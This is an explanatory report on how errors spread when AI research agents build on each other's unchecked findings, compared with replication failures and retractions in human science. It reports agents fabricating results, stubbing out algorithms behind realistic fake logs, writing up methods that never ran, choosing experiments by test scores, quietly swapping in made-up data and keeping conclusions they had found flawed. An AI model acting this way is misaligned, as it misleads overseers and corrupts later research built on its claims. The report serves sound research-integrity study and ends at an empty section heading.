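# Error propagation when AI research agents build on each other's unverified results

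## How research agents come to reuse each other's findings

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter and a literature search, to propose, carry out or write up research with little supervision. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts any system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, such as generating ideas or reviewing manuscripts. Most early systems worked alone, and later runs did not benefit from what earlier runs had learned. Developers have since begun to connect agents through a shared store, here meaning any collection of findings that several agents both write to and read from, such as a preprint server, a knowledge graph, a code or proof library, or a forum.

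An agent that can see what others have tried doesn't have to try it again. But it can also read results that nobody has checked, and a false result can then become a premise of many later results, which is what error propagation means here.

Suppose agent A reports that training a model on easy examples first raises its accuracy by two points. The trick actually has no effect. The two training runs A compared also used different random seeds, and one scored higher by chance. Agent B finds the report, builds the trick into its baseline, and reports that a change of its own adds another point. Agent C reads both reports and writes an explanation of why easy examples should come first. A month later, agent D searches and finds three documents that agree, but all three rely on A's chance result.

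Here, a claim is one statement in the store that can be true or false and that a later result can use as a premise. B's and C's claims are dependents of A's because they use it as a premise, directly or through other claims. A claim is unsound if it is false, or if it rests on a false claim and has no other sufficient support. A dependent of a false claim can therefore still be sound. If A's claim is false, C's explanation has nothing left to explain, but B's change may still add a point, and if B also measured it against a baseline without the trick, that measurement is sufficient support. Sources that together suffice for a claim form a support set, and a claim with two separate support sets still has sufficient support if it loses one.

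### AgentRxiv: readable on upload

AgentRxiv is a preprint server for AI agents and an early, well-documented example of a shared store of findings. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) connected it to Agent Laboratory, an existing system in which language-model agents with roles such as postdoc and engineer review literature, run experiments and write up the results.

When a laboratory finishes a paper, it uploads the file to a server, which extracts the text and some basic metadata. Every other laboratory can then read the paper. A small model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The server converts each search query in the same way, ranks the stored papers by how closely their embeddings match the query's, and returns the top results. The ranking doesn't depend on whether a paper's results are true, so a paper with an invented score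 can rank as high as an honest paper on the same topic. Each new project reads five agent papers from this server and five papers from arXiv, the preprint server that human scientists use.

Schmidgall and Moor gave the laboratory one research direction, which was to improve accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, through reasoning and prompt engineering. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and tested their methods on a cheaper model, gpt-4o mini, which solved 70.2% of the problems with a plain prompt. The best score rose to 78.2% over 40 papers, which took an average of $3.11 and about an hour and twenty minutes each. The agents revised and combined earlier methods without being told to; Meta-Mirror Prompting, for instance, led to Meta-Mirror Prompting 2. When Schmidgall and Moor removed the earlier agent papers and left only arXiv, the scores levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8%.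 Three laboratories sharing one server reached a best score of 79.8%, and they needed seven papers to reach 76.2%, compared with 23 for the single laboratory.

These figures are dated, since much stronger models have replaced both of the ones involved. The 1.6-point difference between one laboratory and three is only eight problems out of 500, and the three laboratories wrote 120 papers to achieve it. Each record is also the best of many attempts on the same 500 problems, which inflates the score. This matters less for the comparison with and without earlier agent papers, because the procedure was otherwise the same and three further runs of the single laboratory averaged 77.4%. Access to earlier findings therefore probably did help.

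Some of those findings were false. Schmidgall and Moor call invented results arguably the most prevalent problem they faced. Agent Laboratory has a step that repairs errors in code, and it often made whatever change would clear the error message, including replacing the core of the algorithm with a placeholder. Sometimes the program then printed realistic progress output while random values determined the accuracy, so a reader of the logs would notice nothing wrong. In other runs, the code crashed and the agent ran out of attempts. The resulting papers usually reported this, but some contained plausible numbers that no experiment had produced.

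A less noticeable failure came from plans that the software could not carry out. Some methods required adjusting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, on models whose interface doesn't allow it. The agent deleted the setting to clear the error, then wrote up the method as if it had worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the writing stage makes these problems worse, because a model scores the draft papers by the criteria of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and likely favors drafts that report higher numbers.

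Humans inspected the code and output of each program before the authors reported an accuracy. This protects the published accuracy curve but does less for the other agents, which could read a paper as soon as it arrived. Schmidgall and Moor describe no step that removed false papers from the server. Accuracy still rose, probably because every project measured its own method on MATH-500 afresh, so a false paper might make its reader waste an attempt without corrupting the next score. Agent C in the example has no such protection, because writing an explanation doesn't involve measuring anything again.

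### Stores in which a program scores the work

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena as an open platform where anyone's agents can work on unsolved problems in mathematics. It opened in March 2026. Each problem has a verifier, a public Python program that scores proposed solutions, so no agent can skip measuring a new result. A leaderboard shows each agent's best result, and agents can download the best solutions and use a forum for discussion. By May 2026, agents had beaten the previous best result on 11 of the 15 problems.

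The best-known case concerns the kissing number in eleven dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The record was 593 when one agent submitted a nearly valid arrangement of 594. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement, replaced the objective with a smoother one, and reduced the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that most of the inner products between the sphere positions were close to whole numbers and set them to exact values, which gave an arrangement the verifier could certify. The organisers later had agents extend the method, and those agents reached 604.

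Borrowing was safe here, unlike on AgentRxiv. KawaiiCorgi did not need to trust the first agent, because a bad starting point would have failed to produce a valid arrangement. But the verifier checks only the solutions. Forum posts go through only a moderation filter, and about a third of the posts on the kissing-number board were attempts to find hidden geometric structure in the numbers, which no program scores. The verifier also needed constant repair. Bianchi and colleagues had to move the kissing-number check to 80-digit arithmetic after launch, because ordinary floating-point precision could not settle whether an arrangement was valid. Agents try hard to exploit any scoring rule, and every accepted result depends on that one piece of code. Bianchi and colleagues also chose problems with verifiers that are objective and take little compute, and they leave open whether the design would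 work in a field like computational biology.

AI companies and research groups run private stores along similar lines. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, shared findings on a forum and uploaded snapshots of their code to common storage. Anthropic says a remote service evaluated the solutions they submitted. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) adds a survey of earlier methods, written by four "librarian" agents before five researchers start, and a separate evaluator whose test data the researchers can't access. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), the forum software attaches an agent's current best score to each of its posts. The score is useful, but it measures the agent's best solution so far, so a post about why a change helped carries the same score whether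 the explanation is right or wrong.

### Graphs, logs and scratch directories

Other developers store findings as separate records with links between them, which makes it easier to see which findings depend on others. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) uses a log that agents can add to but not rewrite, with entries for questions, experiments, findings and decisions. Each finding includes the agent's own assessment of it. *SciMARS* (2026) keeps observations, interpretations, findings and hypotheses in a graph where every record has an author and a version, and the host software enforces the format and the provenance links. These checks don't test whether a finding is true, so a false finding with the correct format and links would pass.

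The records in *AReaL-RSI* (2026) are more detailed. Each one separates the observed result from the proposed interpretation and lists the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and the supporting files. In the training-trick example, such a record would have listed "run two scored two points higher" separately from "training on easy examples first improves accuracy", so B could have accepted the result without the interpretation. But a record still counts as positive when the sender considers the finding supported and usable.

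Agents can also end up sharing a store that nobody set up for sharing. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents worked in an environment with a scratch store that they hadn't been told was shared, and they found and used each other's results within 20 steps. It isn't clear that they wrote for one another. When their tasks depended on each other, agents left notes about equally often whether or not others could see them. In one condition, the model GPT-6 Astra left notes in 50 of 50 trials either way. Whatever the motive, the paper recommends treating any cache or scratch directory that several agents can reach as a communication channel, giving each agent a separate one where sharing isn't intended, and logging who wrote what.

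### Output that outruns review

Where there is no easy way to verify results, somebody has to review the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents papers, computing tools and a scope, sometimes a whole field, but no scientific ideas. They told the agents to make correct and useful progress and not to stop, and required a fresh agent with no memory of the work to review every result. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on one machine, with subscriptions costing $800 a month.

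Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, and 8 proposed experimental programmes in catalysis. The drafts and programme documents total 1,699 pages. The authors estimate that reviewing all 53 items would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. This assumes three working days per item, which they think is more likely too short than too long.

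The authors found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they do not know how much of the rest is sound. Some results have machine-checked proofs, but the authors had not yet compared the formal statements with what the drafts claim. Agents found every error that the authors know of, and no human independently reviewed the same material to see what the agents had missed.

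One of those errors spread within a single project. The agents built a program that produces lower bounds for optimisation problems, with certificates that a second program checks, and they first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models. In a later audit, agents found that the checker had been accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old records passed. The other 81 results had lost their justification because of a fault in one checker, although nobody showed any of the bounds to be false. The agents withdrew the original claim, kept the old records for audit, and certified 203 models in a new run.

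Agents can evidently catch each other's mistakes when told to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five before the final draft. Other loops may have no such instruction, and a loop that keeps running while a human spends seven months on the backlog will keep using results the human has not yet reviewed.

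### What the operator has to decide

Nobody can read everything, so the person who runs a research loop has to make five decisions about where checking will help most.

1. What to admit. An admission check is a test that a claim must pass before other agents may use it as a premise, and its detection rate is the share of unsound claims that it catches. EinsteinArena has such a check for solutions and none for explanations.
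2. What to fix in advance. Preregistration is a time-stamped record of the hypothesis, the measure and the analysis, which the agent makes before it sees any results. In a registered report, reviewers accept the study on its question and method before the results exist.
3. What to repeat. Reproduction means running the original code on the original data to see whether the same numbers come out. Replication means testing the claim again with new data or a new implementation. Reproducing A's lucky run, seeds included, would have confirmed the two points; a replication with fresh seeds would probably have exposed them.
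4. What to record. Provenance is the record of what a claim came from, by which process and by which agent. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces that someone would need to reproduce a run.
5. What to withdraw. Retraction is the withdrawal of a claim or source, with or without a review of its dependents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, looks at two discovery systems, DeepScientist and EvoScientist, whose stored findings steer later experiments. Neither system's developers have demonstrated that a retraction reaches the work built on the withdrawn finding.

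## What human science shows about errors that others built on

Human scientists also have a shared store, the published literature, and they routinely use findings from it that they haven't checked. Over roughly the past fifteen years, several large projects have tested how many of these findings can be replicated, and the poor results became known as the replication crisis. Other researchers have traced what happens to the findings that fail. Their work matters more to someone running agents because it concerns reuse, but it's hard to interpret without the replication rates.

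### How many published findings replicate

The best-known measurement is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. It used the original materials where available and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the reported effect. Of the original studies, 97% had a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect in the replications, expressed as a correlation, was about half the original, 0.197 compared with 0.403.

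Laboratory biology did not do much better, and replicators had trouble even getting started. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and completed 50. Part of the difficulty was that the original papers left out necessary information. The data needed to calculate effect sizes was publicly accessible for only 4 of the 193 experiments, according to Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

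In the completed replications, the median positive effect was 85% smaller than in the originals. If the replications had all been consistent with the original experiments, about 87% should have given a significant result in the same direction, but 43% did. Null results replicated more often than positive ones, with 12 of 15 passing at least three of five tests for replication, compared with 39 of 97 positive results.

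The newest large programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant result with the original pattern for 55.1% of the claims. The rate per paper was 49.3%, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

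These results do not show that half of the findings are false. Tyner and colleagues judged the same data by thirteen methods, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. They had also selected only positive results. A study that overestimates its effect by chance is more likely to report a positive result, so effects would shrink somewhat on replication even if every effect were real.

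Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, checked how well such methods work at the sample sizes typical of SCORE. They concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to decide. When they pooled each original with its replication instead, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, again depending on the method. So a good many of the "failures" may be effects that exist but are much smaller than the original authors reported. (The share that is false outright also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with.)

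A false effect and an exaggerated one cause different problems for work that builds on them. Work that relies only on the direction of an effect can still be sound if the effect turns out to be less than half as large as reported, but work that relies on its size, for instance to decide how many samples the next experiment requires, probably can't.

Errington and colleagues describe clinical trials that built on mouse results another lab failed to reproduce. Earlier research had reported that more than 100 potential drugs slowed ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons, in a mouse model. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested them in the same kind of mice and saw no benefit from any of them. Eight of the compounds went into clinical trials, which cost millions, involved thousands of patients and failed.

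### Citations after a failed replication

Scientists often keep citing findings after they fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap existed before the replication results were published and did not close afterwards. Only 12% of the later citations of failed findings acknowledged the failure.

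Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also counted citations to the papers that cited these findings. Papers citing a finding that failed to replicate averaged 25.6 citations, and papers citing one that replicated averaged 23.7, which is not a significant difference. A reader could not have told from citation counts which papers had the weaker premise.

Experts betting in prediction markets predicted well which findings would replicate, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply a lower standard when a result is interesting, but they can't test this with their data. If something similar happens among agents, ranking stored findings by how often other agents have used them would move some weaker findings up the list.

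Other evidence suggests that scientists do react slightly to a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations of 228 psychology papers before and after someone published a failed replication of each. They estimate that citations fell by 14%, from about 24 to 21 a year, and that the decline grew with time.

Differences in method and sample size can reconcile the two studies. Clark and colleagues used each paper as its own control, whereas Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that replicated, and had only 40 failures. Clark and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the immediate drop in citations takes about 100 papers with their method. Their study is observational, so growing doubt about a whole line of work could have caused some of the decline. But some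 of the remaining citations are critical, so approving citations probably fell by more than 14%. Even so, if a refuted paper keeps most of its citations, other researchers are still building on it.

How readers learn of a refutation seems to affect whether they keep believing the finding. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a refuted finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original authors accepted the refutation.

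*Correction notices in psychology* (2020) puts formal corrections at about one per 100 articles, far below the rate of detectable errors. It cites a study of 35 articles with open data, in which 24 contained at least one value that the checkers could not reproduce without the original authors' help. In 13 of those 24, the problem remained even with that help.

### How one weak claim gained authority

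Greenberg (2009), *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how one claim came to look established, which citation totals don't explain. The claim concerned inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens and wastes muscle. Some researchers believed that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed this belief and mapped the 675 citations among them.

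The map showed several ways authority had grown without new evidence. Authors tended to cite papers that supported the belief and pass over those that weakened or refuted it, which Greenberg calls citation bias. Papers with no data on the question repeated the claim, and other papers then cited them as sources. He calls this amplification, because it adds apparent sources without adding evidence. Authors also cited earlier hypotheses as fact, a form of what Greenberg calls invention. He found similar patterns in grant applications.

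The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, also notes that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. Someone counting papers would have counted one set of supporting data as two. Agent D was in the same position with its three agreeing documents.

Greenberg examined one belief in one small field, so his network doesn't show how common the pattern is. It also doesn't show that the belief is false, only that its standing depended a lot on things other than evidence.

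This kind of distortion doesn't require bad faith, and it has affected accounts of this very research. The Scholarly Kitchen wrongly places the injured muscles in Alzheimer's patients. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that non-replicable papers received 153 more citations, but Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* reported that they receive over 150 times as many. The original paper invites this misreading by saying that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less". An agent that read only the magazine article would store a number that is wrong by a very large factor and attribute it to a respectable source.

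### Two errors that reached thousands of papers

Sometimes the error is in a material or tool that many results depend on. Biologists choose which cultured human cells to use by the tissue the cell line supposedly came from. The HeLa line, which began with cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951, can contaminate other cultures and replace them. In 1967 Stanley Gartler published data showing that it had replaced 18 other lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later found it in more than 40 cultures. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026) describes the disbelief and resentment both men met from colleagues.

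Fifty years after Gartler's paper, Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, counted 32,755 articles that reported research on misidentified cells. They estimated that half a million other papers cite those articles and found no sign that the contamination was decreasing.

The half million papers are the ones somebody would have to check, and the number of unsound claims among them is unknown. Authors also cite papers for background, for methods or to disagree, and an experiment on a process common to all human cells may still be valid if the cells turn out to have come from a different organ. The checking would itself be a serious burden, because a citation does not show whether the citing paper relied on the identity of the cells.

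Researchers kept using contaminated cell lines despite warnings. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* (2024) examined eight HeLa-contaminated lines used as models for a cancer of the upper throat. The number of papers using these lines, and the number of citations to those papers, kept increasing after the contamination was officially announced.

Laboratories often don't check their cell lines for misidentification, although a check exists. *Cell line authentication* (2022) describes three years of manuscripts at a journal that required proof of cell line identity. About 65% of the submissions arrived without valid documents. Of 4,138 human cell lines, 216 (5.2%) were misidentified. A public database now lists 126 of those 216 as misidentified with no known authentic stock, so a one-minute lookup would catch more than half of them.

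The second case involves far fewer papers but shows more clearly how a false result affects the people around it. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein that moves lipids across the cell membrane. Crystallographers use computers to work out such structures from how a protein crystal scatters X-rays. A homemade program in Chang's laboratory had swapped two columns of data. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), a news report in *Science*, explains that this inverted the map from which the group derived the structure.

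The group also used the program on other proteins. The error came to light in September 2006, when Swiss researchers published work in *Nature* that cast serious doubt on the MsbA structure. Chang and his colleagues then retracted three *Science* papers and reported that two papers in other journals also contained incorrect structures. According to Gawrylewski's *Retracted structures*, five of Chang's MsbA papers together received more than 720 citations.

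For those five years, other laboratories had interpreted their own data in terms of the wrong structures. The biochemist Gregory Petsko, quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), said that some scientists could not publish results that seemed to contradict Chang's, and that he knew of at least one whose grant application failed for that reason. The false structures thus also kept out evidence that might have exposed them. Any admission check that compares new claims with those already in the store risks excluding correct claims in the same way.

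Finding the error took an independent group with its own data, because rerunning the same program on the same data would have produced the same inverted map. Chang told Gawrylewski that he hadn't questioned the software at the time and now checks it constantly. His error closely resembles the faulty checker in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, which agents found within weeks during an audit.

### Retracted trials and invented references

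Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point to evidence that retracted papers receive significantly fewer citations, but retraction doesn't reliably lead to corrections in work that already used the paper. Jason Hu's *When Errors Become Consensus* describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for patients with chronic lung disease. The journal retracted the trial paper in 2008 after an inquiry confirmed that data had been falsified. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and clinical discussions were still citing it favourably, almost all without mentioning the retraction, and thousands of further articles had cited those.

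A systematic review gathers the trials on a question and often combines their results into a single average. A doctor who relies on that average is relying on every included trial, and may not know that one of them has been retracted. Even if the trial itself carries a retraction notice, the review remains uncorrected until somebody removes the trial and recalculates the average.

A newer problem is references to papers that never existed. In 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet* and found more than 4,000 fabricated references. Topaz links the problem to the use of AI writing tools in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that nearly 3,000 of the audited papers contained at least one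 fabricated reference, including 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trial studies, and that the rate in 2025 was more than twelve times the rate in 2023.

That is still only about one paper in 900, though Topaz calls the figures underestimates. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the affected papers. None of the retractions was for the fake references, and none of the corrections dealt with them.

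A claim that cites an invented paper may still be true, but the citation gives it no support, and later authors who copy the citation make the claim look supported to their own readers. Few things in a manuscript are easier to check than whether a cited paper exists. Yet Topaz told CBS News that an AI tool had put a fake reference into one of his own papers, and that it got through several layers of peer review before one editor noticed.

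### How far the comparison with agents holds

None of these percentages can be used as the error rate of an agent store, because psychologists measure noisy human behaviour and a language model tuning a training run makes different mistakes. The ways errors spread seem more likely to carry over, since agents also search for earlier work, prefer some of it, summarise it and rarely go back to the data.

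Agents work much faster than human scientists. Hu argues that slowness used to contain errors, because reviews took a long time to compile and textbooks changed gradually. On this view, self-correction works only as long as corrections keep pace with new errors. Hu doesn't measure the two rates against each other, but the argument seems right for agents. The MsbA error lasted five years, and the damage depended on how much work other people did in that time. A laboratory on AgentRxiv finished a paper in about eighty minutes. At that pace, it would write more than 100 papers in the week a human might take to notice a problem.

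Shared models may be the more serious difference. The Swiss group could expose Chang's error because it did not share the faulty step. Errington and colleagues warn that a flaw common to the original experiment and all its replications could invalidate all of them, and two agents running on the same model have much in common. If the model tends to misread a certain statistic, a second agent may well misread it too and report the result as confirmed. Human science also has common components, as the HeLa case shows, so this is a difference of degree. Studies of human laboratories cannot establish how large it is for research agents.

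The first reason for optimism is that agents can keep better records than human scientists usually do. The cancer biologists had to reconstruct experiments from papers that omitted essential details, and they gave up on about three-quarters of them. An agent's code, data and every intermediate step can be logged with almost no effort. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" systems, which automated yeast genetics long before language models, recorded their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form so that anybody could audit each claim. Current developers mostly don't release comparable material, but an operator can require the loop to keep logs and benefit from them without publishing them.

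Rerunning a study's analysis takes little work, but it helps less than one might expect. SCORE also tested reproduction. According to the Center for Open Science's summary, about half of the claims came out precisely the same when the original analysis was rerun on the original data, and about three-quarters came out at least approximately the same. When independent analysts chose their own analysis of the same data, only about a third of the reanalyses landed within a narrow tolerance of the original effect, although most reached the same qualitative conclusion. Reproduction, reanalysis and replication with new data were only modestly correlated. A rerun is therefore a real test of a result, but it does not predict very well whether the result will hold up on new data.

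A second run might not have caught every invented result on AgentRxiv. Without a fixed seed, it would probably have exposed the random accuracies by printing a different number, but a placeholder algorithm could have returned the same number every time. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that claim to close the whole research loop and classify seven as mechanical re-runs. None of the systems built on language models had an externally validated check inside the loop.

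Agents have an advantage over human scientists in correcting errors because they have no careers to protect. Gartler and Nelson-Rees had to persuade people whose careers depended on the contaminated cells, and Eriksson and Simpson's experiments suggest that it makes a real difference when the original authors concede. The store's software can also show a failed replication next to the original finding every time an agent retrieves it, which journals have rarely done.

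But this works only for findings that agents retrieve. Models also learned from the published literature, including its refuted and retracted parts, and Hu points out that retraction notices currently don't change what a model has already learned. An agent can therefore start from a refuted claim that it never looked up, and the store then has no link between that claim and the agent's work through which to pass on a later correction.

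## Estimating how many false results are in the store

How much checking a store needs depends on how many of its claims are false. Studies have mostly examined papers that agents wrote for a test, not a store that agents were using. The error rates they found are a starting point, but an operator still has to measure the rate in their own store.

False claims get in by four routes, and the rates differ a lot between them. Agent A, which reported that training on easy examples first adds two points, could have gone wrong by any of the four:

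1. No experiment produced the number. A's second training run crashed, and A wrote down a plausible score.
2. An experiment produced the number, but A attached it to the wrong run or metric. The two points came from the log of a different model.
3. A reported only the best of several runs. It compared the two methods ten times and wrote up the comparison with the largest gain.
4. The experiment could not support the conclusion. This is what A actually did, with only one run of each method.

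### Invented and misattributed numbers

The 2025 paper on MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, reported fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the coding-agent cases inspected. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure alongside results from its own, much newer benchmark. The 80% combines invented numbers with real ones that some flaw had made worthless. It also describes agents that newer models have since replaced, so it is best read as a historical figure.

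For the newer benchmark, ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents then each wrote a follow-up to every paper. They had no time limit and knew the rules in advance, including that numbers in the paper must trace to a log. GPT-6 Astra judged the follow-ups using the code and logs, and found that 114 of the 135 broke at least one integrity rule. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

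The total combines models with very different results. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have completed work in 11 papers, and its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in 2. An operator who changes models therefore can't keep using the old error rate.

Astra's grades call for caution because some of the papers it judged were its own. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers under the same rules. Opus passed 12 of the 30, while Astra had passed 6. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best marks and the open-weight models the worst, so the ranking of developers looks more reliable than the pass rates.

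A single broken rule was also enough to fail a paper, and some breaches were small, such as reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The share of individual results that are wrong is therefore more useful for a store of claims than the share of papers that failed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their annotators checked 211 reported results from the same benchmark against the agents' files and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were missing altogether. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimated the misattributed share at 81%.

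Dividing 53 by 211 would give too low an error rate because, by design, the sample contains a disproportionate share of numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed. The weighted figures for eight papers held back for a final test allow a rough estimate. The checker confirmed 23% of the numbers in those papers, and about 95% of the confirmed numbers had proper support. Of the other 77%, 57% had proper support. Overall, about 66% of the numbers had support and roughly one in three did not. Eight papers is a very small sample, and GPT-6 Astra wrote none of them, so a loop running on the best current model may do much better.

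Most of the misattributed numbers look like clerical errors. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum gates, but in the files 1.57 was a time in seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one seed's result as the average over several. These errors can do as much damage as invented numbers. If an agent reports the baseline's score as the score of its new method, everything that builds on that claim starts from a result that nobody obtained. The errors are also hard to notice, because someone who searches the files for the number will usually find it.

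Invented results seem less common, at least in stronger models. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on the same 100 research tasks, most of them open-ended questions from recently published papers. A judge agent read every report together with its code, data and logs. It found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

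An auditor who counts every missing number as a fabrication will overstate the problem. Some of the six numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not find came from earlier literature, and agents had apparently worked out others while writing and never saved them.

### The best of several runs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source systems report results selectively: Agent Laboratory, which wrote the papers on AgentRxiv, and AI Scientist v2. In both systems, a scoring step picks one of several finished experiments to develop further or report. That step could see the results on the test set, the data held back to estimate how a method will do on new cases. The estimate is fair only if the test results play no part in the choice. The more candidates an agent chooses from, the more the best score depends on luck.

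To see whether test results affected which experiment the agents picked, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores within sets of five experiments, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results now had the best test result. AI Scientist v2 then picked that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

The same study also found undisclosed changes to the data. Luo and colleagues flipped a known share of the labels at random, so accuracy on the supplied data should have been no higher than about 80% in some runs and 70% in others. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in 3 of 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper.

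Both systems are old and ran on models far behind today's, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to a current loop. But the habit has not disappeared. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026. Its agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

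There is no good current estimate of how often agents report results selectively. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found selective reporting in only 5% of the checks that looked for it. That is somewhat reassuring, but the judge can't count runs that the agent didn't log.

### Conclusions that the experiment cannot support

A report can reach a wrong conclusion even when all its numbers are correct. In 77.5% of their 800 runs, Fei and colleagues found a conclusion that the method did not support. In 52.5%, an experiment did not test the hypothesis the agent said it tested. In 60.5%, the report contained a claim that no run supported.

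One agent compared a simple, interpretable model for forecasting building energy loads with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely trained and did little better than predicting the average. The agent noticed this and called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section, but still put the 22.4% at the start of the abstract. An agent that searched the store and read only abstracts would pick up the claim without learning that the first agent had withdrawn it.

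In 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An operator can find many bad claims with little effort by reading the agents' self-reviews. This doesn't give an estimate of the total, because the self-reviews leave out every flaw the agent overlooked.

These percentages count runs with at least one instance of a problem, so the share of false claims will be lower. They also depend on the judge's accuracy. In 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85% of the problems the judge reported were ones the experts had recorded, and the judge found about 81% of all the problems the experts recorded. Fei and colleagues don't give the judge's accuracy for each type of problem.

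The August study found unsupported claims at nearly the same rate in all eight systems and concluded that stronger models were unlikely to eliminate them. The evidence from October suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for reports that misdescribe the work. Lee and colleagues found mismatches between paper and code in all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8, which had the fewest problems of the eight systems in the August study. They found mismatches in 5 of the papers by Opus 5.5 and in none by GPT-6 Astra. Weak reasoning from the results has been harder to eliminate. The judge rated the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 of the 135 papers, and no paper met the standard the scientists had set.

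### False positives in honest work

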